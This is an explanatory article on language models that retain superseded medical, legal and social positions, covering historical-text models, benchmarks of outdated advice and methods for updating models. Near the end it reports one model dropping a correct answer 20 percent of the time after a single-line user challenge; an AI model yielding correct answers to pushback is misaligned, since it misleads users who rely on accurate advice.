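Claude Haiku 4.5 is a real example of the case in the last row, because Anthropic released it about a week before the choking advice changed. Downloadable models have no retirement date, and anyone with a copy of LLaMA 2 can still run it.

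Replacing the model with a newer one fixes the second and third rows. It may not fix the first, because the newer model's training data probably contains the same old documents. For a change made in 2016, the risk can therefore last through several generations of models, even if each has an up-to-date cutoff.

### Fine-tuning as a second layer

After pretraining, a model may have learned both the old position and the new, and fine-tuning affects which one it gives. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on several thousand questions with the answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning any year. Its score on other questions about 2022 rose from 17 to 28. The improvement was no larger for questions resembling the training examples, which suggests that fine-tuning had mainly brought out answers the model already had. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 made the model 2.8 times as accurate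 about 2010.

Fine-tuning the model on Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions and answers, accidentally produced a similar effect. The model's answers moved towards 2017, probably because much of the information in the set dates from about then.

An OpenAI experiment from 2021 showed that a small number of examples can also change a model's stance. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On human appearance, for instance, they wanted it to treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote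 answers of 40 to 340 words, and the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. Three raters, who didn't know which model had produced an answer, scored how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher on every topic, and the largest models changed most. On most tests of general ability, the largest model trained on those answers scored within one percentage point of the original. The 80 answers total at most about 27,000 words, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's pretraining data.

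The experiment has limits as evidence about frozen positions. Raters judged whether answers fitted the written position, but nobody tested whether the model would still take the old position if a user pushed. As an odd side effect, the word that the largest model most often associated with Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that their positions reflected only a US cultural perspective.

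The positions also reflected a single year, so reusing the 80 answers in 2026 could move a newer model back towards the positions of 2021. Still, a developer may be able to correct a model's outdated position without outweighing every old document on the web.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained language models on no text from after a chosen historical date, except any included by mistake. If an official position was reversed after that date, such a model has only the old position to learn.

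| Model | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, from 1700 on | 1913 |

Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne developed Ranke-4B. Its versions have different training cutoffs, so a researcher can ask each one the same question and compare the answers across dates, much as one can ask which view of homosexuality was considered fringe in 1970, 1974 and 1990.

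*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. All of it came from paper, and scanning errors make text harder to learn from. A model trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed.

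Talkie's developers couldn't use modern conversations to turn it into a chatbot, because those would have brought in modern attitudes. They fine-tuned it instead on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then trained it on ratings of its answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reverse of training a new model on old ratings. They concede that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier, smaller talkie came out of this stage answering in lists, like a modern website.

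Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter with TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Almost 98 percent of its text comes from books in Harvard's library, and they removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from that text. In fine-tuning, every answer could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

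Later text got into both talkie and TypewriterLM anyway. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. It had also learned details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say the later text may have come from modern documents with the wrong date or old books with modern introductions. TypewriterLM gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these to journals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

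Many Chinese books have no date, so the first version of Liu's software assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When the resulting model was asked to continue a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it began the name of the next. After fixing the software, Liu still found a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its editor from 1924.

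Leaks of facts seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about events after their cutoffs. Even by the looser of two standards, talkie showed knowledge of 0.9 percent of them and TypewriterLM of at most 0.6 percent. But by the same standard, TypewriterLM could describe only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff, and a model that recalls so little will not leak much. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts, which matters here because a position such as the one psychiatry dropped in 1973 is partly a value judgement.

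Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reprints an example of a frozen position, talkie's answer on how a man should call on a lady. He should leave one of his own cards, not stay too long, and call at most once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. The answer presents these as the rules, with no sign that they belong to a particular time. They may have been old-fashioned even in 1930, because one of the manuals used in talkie's fine-tuning dates from 1859. If so, talkie's position is outdated even for its own period, and a modern model's can be too, for the same reasons.

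Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and warns in *Wieszcz-XIX* that they reproduce the prejudices of the time, including antisemitic statements. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can also offend users. None of these models is a fair sample of what people thought, because the surviving books and newspapers overrepresent the educated and the wealthy.

A modern model told to answer as if it were 1913 may still write like a modern one, though prompting it takes much less work than training a new model on old books. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. Software that estimates when a text was written placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of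 one did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 came much closer to the real dates, though it was less coherent.

Software mistook the output of a modern model fine-tuned on period text for real period writing, but experts usually did not. Given one real passage and three imitations, the experts picked the real one 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30 percent. Some of the modern models' answers were recognizable as imitations because they included remarks that something was not yet known in 1914.

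Newer models do much better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 and the chat version of talkie scored 23. Astra also matched the style of a requested date more closely. On the hardest tasks, such as writing what a particular kind of author might have said in a given year, Astra scored 71 and talkie scored 33. Real passages average about 90 on the same scale.

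The modern models' remaining errors are mostly exaggerations. They overdo whatever separates the period from the present, so characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women become too pious. If they also do this for later periods, a modern model told to play a psychiatrist of 1970 might sound harsher than Lionel Ovesey did in *The New York Times*. In a different test, Underwood and colleagues measured how much probability each downloadable model gave to real passages compared with false or anachronistic ones. Talkie came first, ahead of a modern model more than five times its size.

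## Measuring how much superseded advice models still give

A model trained only on text from before 1931 can hardly avoid giving superseded positions. Measuring how often an ordinary chatbot does so is harder, because a wrong answer may come from an old guideline, a misread question or a guess. Two studies of medical advice tried to measure this and got very different rates, partly because they scored the answers differently.

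### 512 questions whose verdict changed

Vladika and colleagues started with the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Most of the 16,501 reviews had never been updated. The other 4,379 formed 1,535 groups, each covering one question at different dates, and in 512 groups the verdict had changed. MedChangeQA consists of those 512 questions, each with its newest verdict and the most recent earlier verdict that differed. A physician and a colleague trained in biomedical engineering checked all the verdicts by hand.

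The researchers asked eight models for a verdict and an explanation on each question, without giving them any documents or a date. They scored the answers twice, first against the old verdicts and then against the newest ones. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and gives the three verdicts equal weight, however common each one is.

| Model | Gave the superseded verdict | F1, old verdicts as key | F1, newest verdicts as key | F1, all 16,501 reviews |
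|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 | 42.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 | 43.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 | 37.9 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 | 36.5 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 | 40.9 |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, though Mistral did so by only 0.2 points.

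Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give a superseded verdict because of faulty logic or a misread question, rather than because it remembered the old verdict. The mix of labels also skews the results. Of the 512 old verdicts, 237 are "not enough information", compared with 160 of the newest. A program with no medical knowledge that always answered "not enough information" would therefore give the superseded verdict 46 percent of the time, more often than any of the eight models. One that always answered "supported" would give it only 30 percent of the time and look more current than all eight. The F1 scores don't remove this effect, since the first program would score 21 on the old key and 16 on the new one, a wider gap in favour of the old verdicts than any real model showed.

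If the models had simply memorised the old verdicts, they should have done about as well on the old key as on the whole collection. The last column of the table shows that all eight did worse, most by a wide margin. Questions whose verdict has changed may just be harder, since the evidence on them was probably borderline to begin with.

The old reviews cited in the models' explanations are better evidence of memory, and the researchers found that these citations were the most common reason for a wrong label. But BioMistral mentioned Cochrane in 2,067 of its 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o mentioned it in two answers, so readers can rarely tell from GPT-4o's explanations which review, if any, an answer came from.

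Older reviews appeared more often in the training text of OLMo 2, the only model for which the researchers could check, but this is weaker evidence. They counted how often each review's title appeared and averaged the counts by year, so the figures don't connect any wrong answer to a specific old review. OLMo 2 also gave the superseded verdict least often of the eight models, which would be unexpected if the frequency of old text alone explained the wrong answers.

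### 721 guideline changes, with the old advice among the options

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote questions that include the old advice among the possible answers. They collected guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and used a language model to link each one to earlier versions from the same organisation on the same topic. This produced 3,411 guideline histories, including one for the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, whose treatment advice changed as new drugs arrived. Where the full text of both versions was available, one model extracted the differences between the newest version and each older one, and a second discarded pairs that did not directly conflict or differ in substance. The remaining 721 differences became the questions of TempoMed-Bench.

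Each question names the year of the newest guideline and offers five answers: the current advice, the old advice, two plausible alternatives that neither version recommends, and "I don't know". The researchers asked every question with the options in three different orders, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Current advice | Old advice | Either alternative | "I don't know" | No valid answer |
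|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 chose the old advice about ten times as often as it chose the average alternative. Guessing would not produce that pattern, so this is much stronger evidence of remembered advice than a wrong label in MedChangeQA. It isn't conclusive, because a language model made up the alternatives, whereas specialists wrote the old advice for real patients. A model that didn't remember the old guideline might still choose the old advice because it was more plausible. Alternatives taken from another body's real guidelines would have been a fairer comparison.

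The newest guidelines in the test date from 2008 to 2026. Accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text, which would explain the decline before the cutoff but not the correct answers after it. Some of those answers may come from earlier research that already supported the same advice. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* adds that a model can follow some recommendations it has never seen just by being empathetic and respectful. In a multiple-choice test, a model can also pick whichever option sounds most modern.

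The researchers also changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old advice the correct answer. Depending on the model, accuracy was 25 to 54 percent of what it had been for current guidance. So models that sometimes gave the old advice in answer to questions about current guidance often failed to give it when the question specified the earlier year. Both can happen because a model can learn a piece of advice without learning when it applied.

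A stricter test used guidelines with exactly two versions. For every year from 2000 to 2026, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with the old statement and with the new one, according to the latest guideline at that time. Correct answers would switch from the old statement to the new in the year of the change. GPT-5's answers did this in 3.6 percent of cases and switched in the wrong year in another 5.5 percent. In 12.7 percent, GPT-5 agreed with the new statement for every year, even those before it was issued. The remaining 78.2 percent fit none of the patterns the researchers had defined. Three smaller models never produced the correct pattern. The test is demanding because each case requires 54 consistent answers, and the percentages imply only about 55 cases.

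### Why the two rates differ

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which gave the superseded answer 39.4 percent of the time in MedChangeQA and 7.6 percent in TempoMed-Bench. Since the model was the same, most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

One reason is that GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to over a third of the TempoMed-Bench questions. MedChangeQA had no such option, since its "not enough information" answer is a verdict on the research. Naming the year of the newest guideline probably helped too. The tests also differ in that guidelines tell doctors what to do, while Cochrane reviews make a fine distinction between "may help a little" and "not enough information", which a model can get wrong without being out of date.

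TempoMed-Bench better measures how often models give old advice instead of new. But neither test's rate estimates how often users receive outdated advice, because both tests include only questions whose answers changed, unlike most questions people ask. The studies agree that models answer questions about recent medicine less accurately than questions about older medicine, and that the decline starts well before the cutoff. In the larger Cochrane collection, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before it.

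### Newer models

GPT-5 was no longer a leading model by late 2026. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models, most of them newer, on 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and which drugs it subsidises. When the models were given no documents, accuracy ranged from 51.5 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro. These scores count every kind of error, but for the ten models tested in July, Epstein also tried to trace each wrong answer to a source and could classify 153 of the 571. Two thirds of those 153 gave a superseded Australian rule, 22 percent gave another country's rule, and 12 percent matched no rule anywhere. Superseded rules account for at least 18 percent of the 571 wrong answers, and possibly many more.

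One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. This is only one question, but it shows that a model can score above 90 percent overall and still miss a recent change.

The study of Google's Gemini models by Bergamaschi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The seven models averaged 70.9 percent on cases where the advice had recently changed, and scored between 71.6 and 83.1 percent on a general set of 3,200 cases. The comparison is rough because the grading of the changed cases focused on the new recommendation. Bergamaschi and colleagues report that the models often gave superseded advice, but their score measures agreement with the new advice and doesn't separate old answers from other mistakes.

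A small legal study compared changed and unchanged rules more directly. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity on Indian contract law. On 20 cases about settled doctrine, the three scored between 80 and 100 percent. On ten cases about court remedies, an area that Parliament amended in 2018, they scored 70, 50 and 60 percent. ChatGPT's drop from 100 to 70 percent amounts to only three mistakes, and the amended area might be harder for other reasons. But GPT-5.2 was released more than seven years after the amendment, so its training cutoff can't explain the mistakes.

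### Social and moral positions

The closest evidence on social and moral questions concerns what populations believe rather than what official bodies say. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared answers from Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with the World Values Survey, which has for decades asked people in many countries about subjects such as religion, abortion and homosexuality. The researchers asked each model to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer, first without specifying a year and then for the year of each survey.

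When given no year, the models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed position but several years behind it. They captured only part of the change across the survey years, and they showed change in countries that had changed little. They rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country's values moved one way and then back. If models handle official positions similarly, they may do worst when an official body returns to an earlier view, as the US Preventive Services Task Force did on the starting age for mammograms.

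An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), compared models with the three latest waves of the same survey on 75 shared questions and found the closest match with the most recent wave. This seems more reassuring, but the waves are years apart, so a model could match the latest one best and still be several years behind. Fine-tuning may also move models toward current opinion, since the people who rate their answers hold present-day views.

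Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard equation used to include an adjustment for race, which specialists have since rejected. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models often gave race-based equations when asked how to make the estimate. The paper describes a less direct test, in which three models estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients, labelled Black or White. If a model's estimates differ by race for otherwise similar patients, it is still applying the adjustment, whatever equation it gives when asked.

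### When the answer key is out of date

A test of current knowledge needs current answers, which can also become outdated. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* shows how misleading an old answer key can be. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on recent guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. They tested it on an existing benchmark, MedGUIDE, and on a new set of cases whose answers matched current standards.

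| Test | Questions that still match current guidance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, MedGUIDE | 43.8% | 32.7 | 23.2 |
| Lung cancer, new cases | All | 44.8 | 58.4 |
| Liver cancer, MedGUIDE | 92.2% | 63.1 | 82.1 |
| Liver cancer, new cases | All | 63.9 | 80.8 |

The model improved on both tests for the liver cancer guidelines, which serve as a control because they had barely changed. The network revises them one to three times a year, and its lung cancer guidelines four to six times. The improvement on liver cancer is evidence against the conclusion a reader might draw from the first row alone, that the training had damaged the model.

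The outdated key only partly explains the result in the first row. A model that knew current guidance perfectly should still have scored about 44 against that key, by correctly answering the questions where it was still valid. The trained model scored 23.2, so it also got many of those questions wrong. The two lung cancer tests also contain different questions, and the new cases are about staging, or working out how far a cancer has spread.

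Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, scored 85.1 on the same lung cancer key. This high score is a reason for concern because the still-valid questions account for only 43.8 points. Even if the model answered all of those correctly, the other 41.3 points must come from questions that no longer match current guidance. If the right answer to each of those has changed, the model gave superseded advice on nearly three quarters of them.

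One answer in Epstein's key was outdated. The question was how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after an episode of acute rheumatic fever that left the heart unharmed. Epstein took the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had reduced the ten years to five in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current figure and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old one and were marked correct.

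Epstein's software automatically fetched each source again and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there. It missed this error, presumably because the 2017 article had not changed. Such a check can detect an edited page but not a newer document that replaces it. A tester also can't correct the answer key by using the most common answer among models. On a billing question, eight of nine models gave the same wrong answer.

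The old answer is sometimes the right one, because a lawyer handling a dispute that arose under a since-repealed law needs that law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, draws on dated court decisions. Scoring a model's answers to these cases against current law measures changes in the law as well as the model's reasoning, though applying the current text rarely reverses the verdict.

### A procedure for finding frozen positions

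These studies suggest a way to test a model for frozen positions in four steps.

1. **List dated changes.** For each one, record the old wording, the new wording, the date and the official document. Software can do much of this by comparing editions. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a Gemini model to compare two editions of a medical reference and found changes of clinical substance in 140 of 283 revised topics. Reversals need a separate list from additions. Of the 1,709 guideline revisions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, only 148 replaced or withdrew earlier advice, and 541 simply added something.
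2. **Ask each question three ways.** Ask it without a date, for a year before the change and for a year after it. For choking, the tester would ask what a rescuer should do for an adult, then what American guidelines advised in 2022, and then what they advise in 2026. Each version needs several wordings.
3. **Add unchanged controls.** These are questions from the same bodies whose answers have stayed the same, each with a plausible wrong answer to play the part of the old advice. The American limit on saturated fat is a good one, because the headlines of January 2026 suggested a reversal that didn't happen.
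4. **Score each answer as old, new or neither.** Free-text answers also need a category for mixtures, such as a recommendation that names the new drug but keeps the old dose. Refusals should have their own category, or a cautious model will look ignorant.

Suppose a tester does this for 100 changes and 100 controls, with these made-up results for the changes:

| No date | Year before | Year after | Changes | Likely meaning |
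|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Old | New | 25 | The model has learned both positions and their order |
| New | New | New | 35 | It has learned the new position but not the history |
| Old | Old | New | 12 | It has learned the new position but gives the old one by default |
| Old | Old | Old | 18 | The old position is frozen, even when the user names the year |
| Neither | Any | Any | 10 | It is wrong or confused in some other way |

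Without a date, the model gave the old advice for 30 of the 100 changes. On the controls, it chose the plausible wrong answer 6 times. Ordinary error therefore explains about 6 of the 30, and the other 24 or so probably reflect superseded advice. With samples this small, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 14 to 34. This estimate is precise enough to show that the model still gives superseded advice, but not to rank it against a similar model.

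The pattern also helps a developer choose a fix. In the 12 cases in the third row, the model already has the new advice, and stating today's date in its instructions might be enough to make it give that advice. The 18 cases in the fourth row need more work, and the tester should divide them by date. If 5 of those changes came after the training cutoff, the training data could not have included them. The other 13 would then have come before the cutoff, so a newer cutoff alone may not help with those.

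### What the procedure misses

The biggest gap in these measurements is changes that nobody has listed. Organisations announce some reversals prominently but make others by quietly editing a page, as YouTube did with its mask rules. Automatic comparison can find these edits only if someone has kept both versions. Lists also tend to favour English-language organisations, and to favour medicine, which publishes dated editions, over professions that rarely publish their positions that way.

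A tester can find some of the missing changes by asking the model about current official rules and checking whether each wrong answer used to be right, as Epstein did. This method requires no list of changes, but it is slow, and in Epstein's case it left 418 of the 571 wrong answers unexplained. Epstein also favoured rules that are precise and easy to get wrong, so a tester who wants to know how common superseded answers are should draw the rules at random.

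Even for listed changes, a model can answer a direct question correctly and still retain some of the old position. It may state the new kidney equation but still apply the race adjustment to a patient. It may give the new position but describe it as controversial, which a count of old and new answers would record as a success. It may also drop the new position when a user objects. In an experiment on the ten models tested in July, Epstein challenged correct answers with a single line. Most models usually kept their answer, but one dropped the correct answer 20 percent of the time.

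Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data, and the developer may then fix those answers and no others. Epstein kept 112 of the 142 questions private for this reason. Outsiders therefore can't check the private answer key for errors like the outdated rheumatic fever answer, which was in one of the 30 public questions.

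## Ways to bring a model up to date, and how well they work

A developer can correct a model's outdated position by changing the model itself, through retraining, continued pretraining, fine-tuning or knowledge editing. The developer can also change the text the model works from, through retrieval or a dated instruction. No method is reliable by itself. Even when given evidence from the new guideline, the strongest model in the largest test fully carried out only 78 percent of the changes.

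### Retraining and continued pretraining

To retrain, a developer collects text up to a new cutoff, pretrains a new model on it from scratch, and repeats the fine-tuning and testing. This is the most expensive method. Developers don't retrain just to correct one piece of advice, so this method doesn't add a reversal until they train the next model.

Retraining does little when documents stating the old position outnumber those stating the new one. For the made-up agency that reversed its dietary advice in 2015, two more years of text at the same rates would add 24 documents with the old advice and 60 with the new. That would raise the probability of the new advice only from 25 to 28 percent.

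A developer can help bring a model up to date by repeating trusted documents in the training data or adding dates to them. Deleting the old documents would also work, but someone would have to find them all, and a historian or a lawyer could then no longer use the model to find out what an agency advised in 2010.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on newer text, still by predicting the next token. It takes less computation than training from scratch, though *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* still describes the amount required as high. In the example, the text from the two added years favours the new advice by 60 documents to 24, so training on that text alone pushes the model towards the new advice. The typical failure is forgetting, in which the model's weights shift to fit the new text and it gets worse at things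 that haven't changed. Developers usually counter this by mixing older text back in, but in this example the older text contains the old advice.

### Fine-tuning on the changes

A developer can also write training examples about the changes themselves. The August 2026 cancer study, whose lung cancer test had an outdated answer key, compared this approach with retrieval and editing on one small model, Qwen3-4B.

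The researchers took current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines and asked the model whether each was correct. When it rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and how the two differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, then turned the material into training questions in four formats. The model's alternative was not always an earlier official position, so the training corrected other errors as well as outdated positions.

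Three of the formats deal with one patient at a time. The model writes a short answer, fills in a blank or selects every correct option from a list. The fourth, extended matching, puts several patients under one shared list of answers. For example, a question might describe a choking adult, a choking infant and someone who has passed out, with a single list of first steps for all three. The model then has to learn which step goes with which person, as well as that the advice has changed.

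All four formats used the same 2,530 patient cases. Clinical reviewers checked a tenth of the questions in each round and passed 94.8 percent of those in the final audit, so perhaps one in twenty unchecked questions is faulty. The researchers trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a much smaller set of added numbers. This keeps computing costs low, and most of the expense is in writing and checking the examples.

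They tested the results on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases from an American cancer registry in which the model must work out how far a cancer has spread. To check whether the update had made the model worse at other tasks, they also used HealthBench Professional, which scores models on real questions from clinicians.

| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasons | HealthBench Professional |
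|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning, multiple selection | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuning, fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Retrieval, basic | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval, CARE | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| Editing, RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
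| Editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Extended matching did best in every column. It brought a model small enough for a laptop to within a point of GPT-5.4 on staging (65.1 percent), though GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high on HealthBench Professional. The format also did best on the other Qwen3 sizes the researchers tried, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and on a Llama model. All four formats contained the same recommendations, so a developer who fine-tunes on a list of changes should also consider how to phrase them.

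These results are weaker evidence about frozen positions than they look, because a frozen position would show only in cases where going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer. The researchers identified about 50 such cases, 2.5 percent of the test. Extended matching raised accuracy on them from 56 to 62 percent, a gain of three cases. Multiple selection did equally well, and filling in blanks did slightly worse than no update.

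### Knowledge editing

Editing is meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. The editor writes a prompt, such as "For a choking adult, the American Heart Association's first step is", and the completion it should have. Software finds weights that strongly affect the completion and calculates a small change to them that makes the new completion the most probable, while changing the model's output on other subjects as little as possible. AlphaEdit works roughly this way. RECIPE leaves the weights unchanged and stores each correction as a short learned prefix, which software attaches to questions that seem related. Neither method requires a new round of pretraining, so editing is attractive for a single urgent correction.

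In the cancer comparison, AlphaEdit and RECIPE both seriously damaged the model. AlphaEdit barely improved staging and lowered the model's HealthBench Professional score by about 65 percent. With RECIPE, the model named the correct stage more often than with three of the four fine-tuning formats. But it gave the correct stage with correct reasons less often than before the update, and its HealthBench Professional score fell by 60 percent.

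The comparison may be somewhat unfair to editing. Researchers developed these methods largely on short facts, such as who holds an office, whereas cancer guidelines depend on many conditions. The study was also mainly about fine-tuning formats, so the rival methods may have been tuned less thoroughly. Even so, a loss of that size on ordinary clinical questions would rule out either method for a medical product.

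An edit can also change what a model states without changing how it treats a case, as could happen with the kidney equation.

### Stating the date

The easiest method is to add a line to the model's instructions, such as "Today is 5 December 2026. Give the advice in force on this date." This adds a few words to each prompt, and it works only if the model has already learned the current advice.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested this on four downloadable models. The researchers selected cases in which a model gave an outdated fact by default but could also produce the newer one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. Intervening on the model's internal activity at a single upper layer changed the answer in 72 to 85 percent, further evidence that the model already contained the newer fact.

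Those percentages exclude cases where the model had never learned the newer fact, so the benefit across all outdated answers would be smaller. The researchers' automatic detector for these conflicts did little better than chance, so a developer can't add the date only where it is needed. But adding it to every conversation takes almost no extra computation.

### When chatbots choose to search

Web search can supply advice published after a model's training cutoff, but many chatbots search only when the model generates a search request. A model that gives a high probability to the old answer may not generate one.

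Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others. These rates look close to ideal, though they depended partly on how the questions were worded. GPT-5 mini searched on 98 percent of the news questions that contained a cue such as "2025" or "recent", and on 82 percent of those that didn't. For Mistral Small the figures were 34 and 2 percent. It often picked "not enough information" without searching.

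The study is preliminary. The researchers ran each question once, couldn't tell when Gemini had searched, and discovered afterwards that GPT-5 mini had never received the instruction to search sparingly. They also didn't test superseded advice. Still, "What should I do if an adult is choking?" contains no date or recent event and has a textbook answer, so it resembles the study's general-knowledge questions much more than its news questions. The two best searchers almost never looked anything up for the general-knowledge questions.

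*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched in about 6 percent of exchanges and Claude in under 3 percent. The share has been rising, but health questions lead to a search less often than travel questions.

The researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to each model. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Developers' instructions explain some of the variation. o4-mini, an OpenAI model, searched for 634 prompts with its usual instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. But GPT-5.3-chat still searched for only 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so most of the difference comes from the models themselves. Whether a user gets the current choking advice may therefore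 depend on which chatbot they use.

Every model's answers scored highest on the prompts it answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at judging when they can do without search. That is reasonable for ordinary questions, but the scores are weak evidence for it on questions about positions that have been reversed. The unsearched prompts may have been easier. Language models also did the scoring, and one that had learned the same outdated advice could have marked it as factual.

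A developer could make the chatbot search every time, but this would add expense and delay. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also found that search improved models' answers to answerable questions but made them worse at declining unanswerable ones. This could be a problem for topics such as the 58 services for which the US Preventive Services Task Force finds the evidence insufficient. A search on one of them might return enough web pages with confident claims that the model gives a confident answer. The study also found that models declined much more often when the retrieved text contained evidence against an answer, so retrieving the Task Force's statement should help. A sensible compromise is to require a search of official sources for subjects such as first aid and drug doses, and let the model decide whether to search on other subjects.

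### When a document and the training disagree

After a chatbot's software adds passages from search results to the prompt, the model may still handle a knowledge conflict badly. It may keep its old answer even though the document is correct, or give up a correct answer because the document is bad or outdated.

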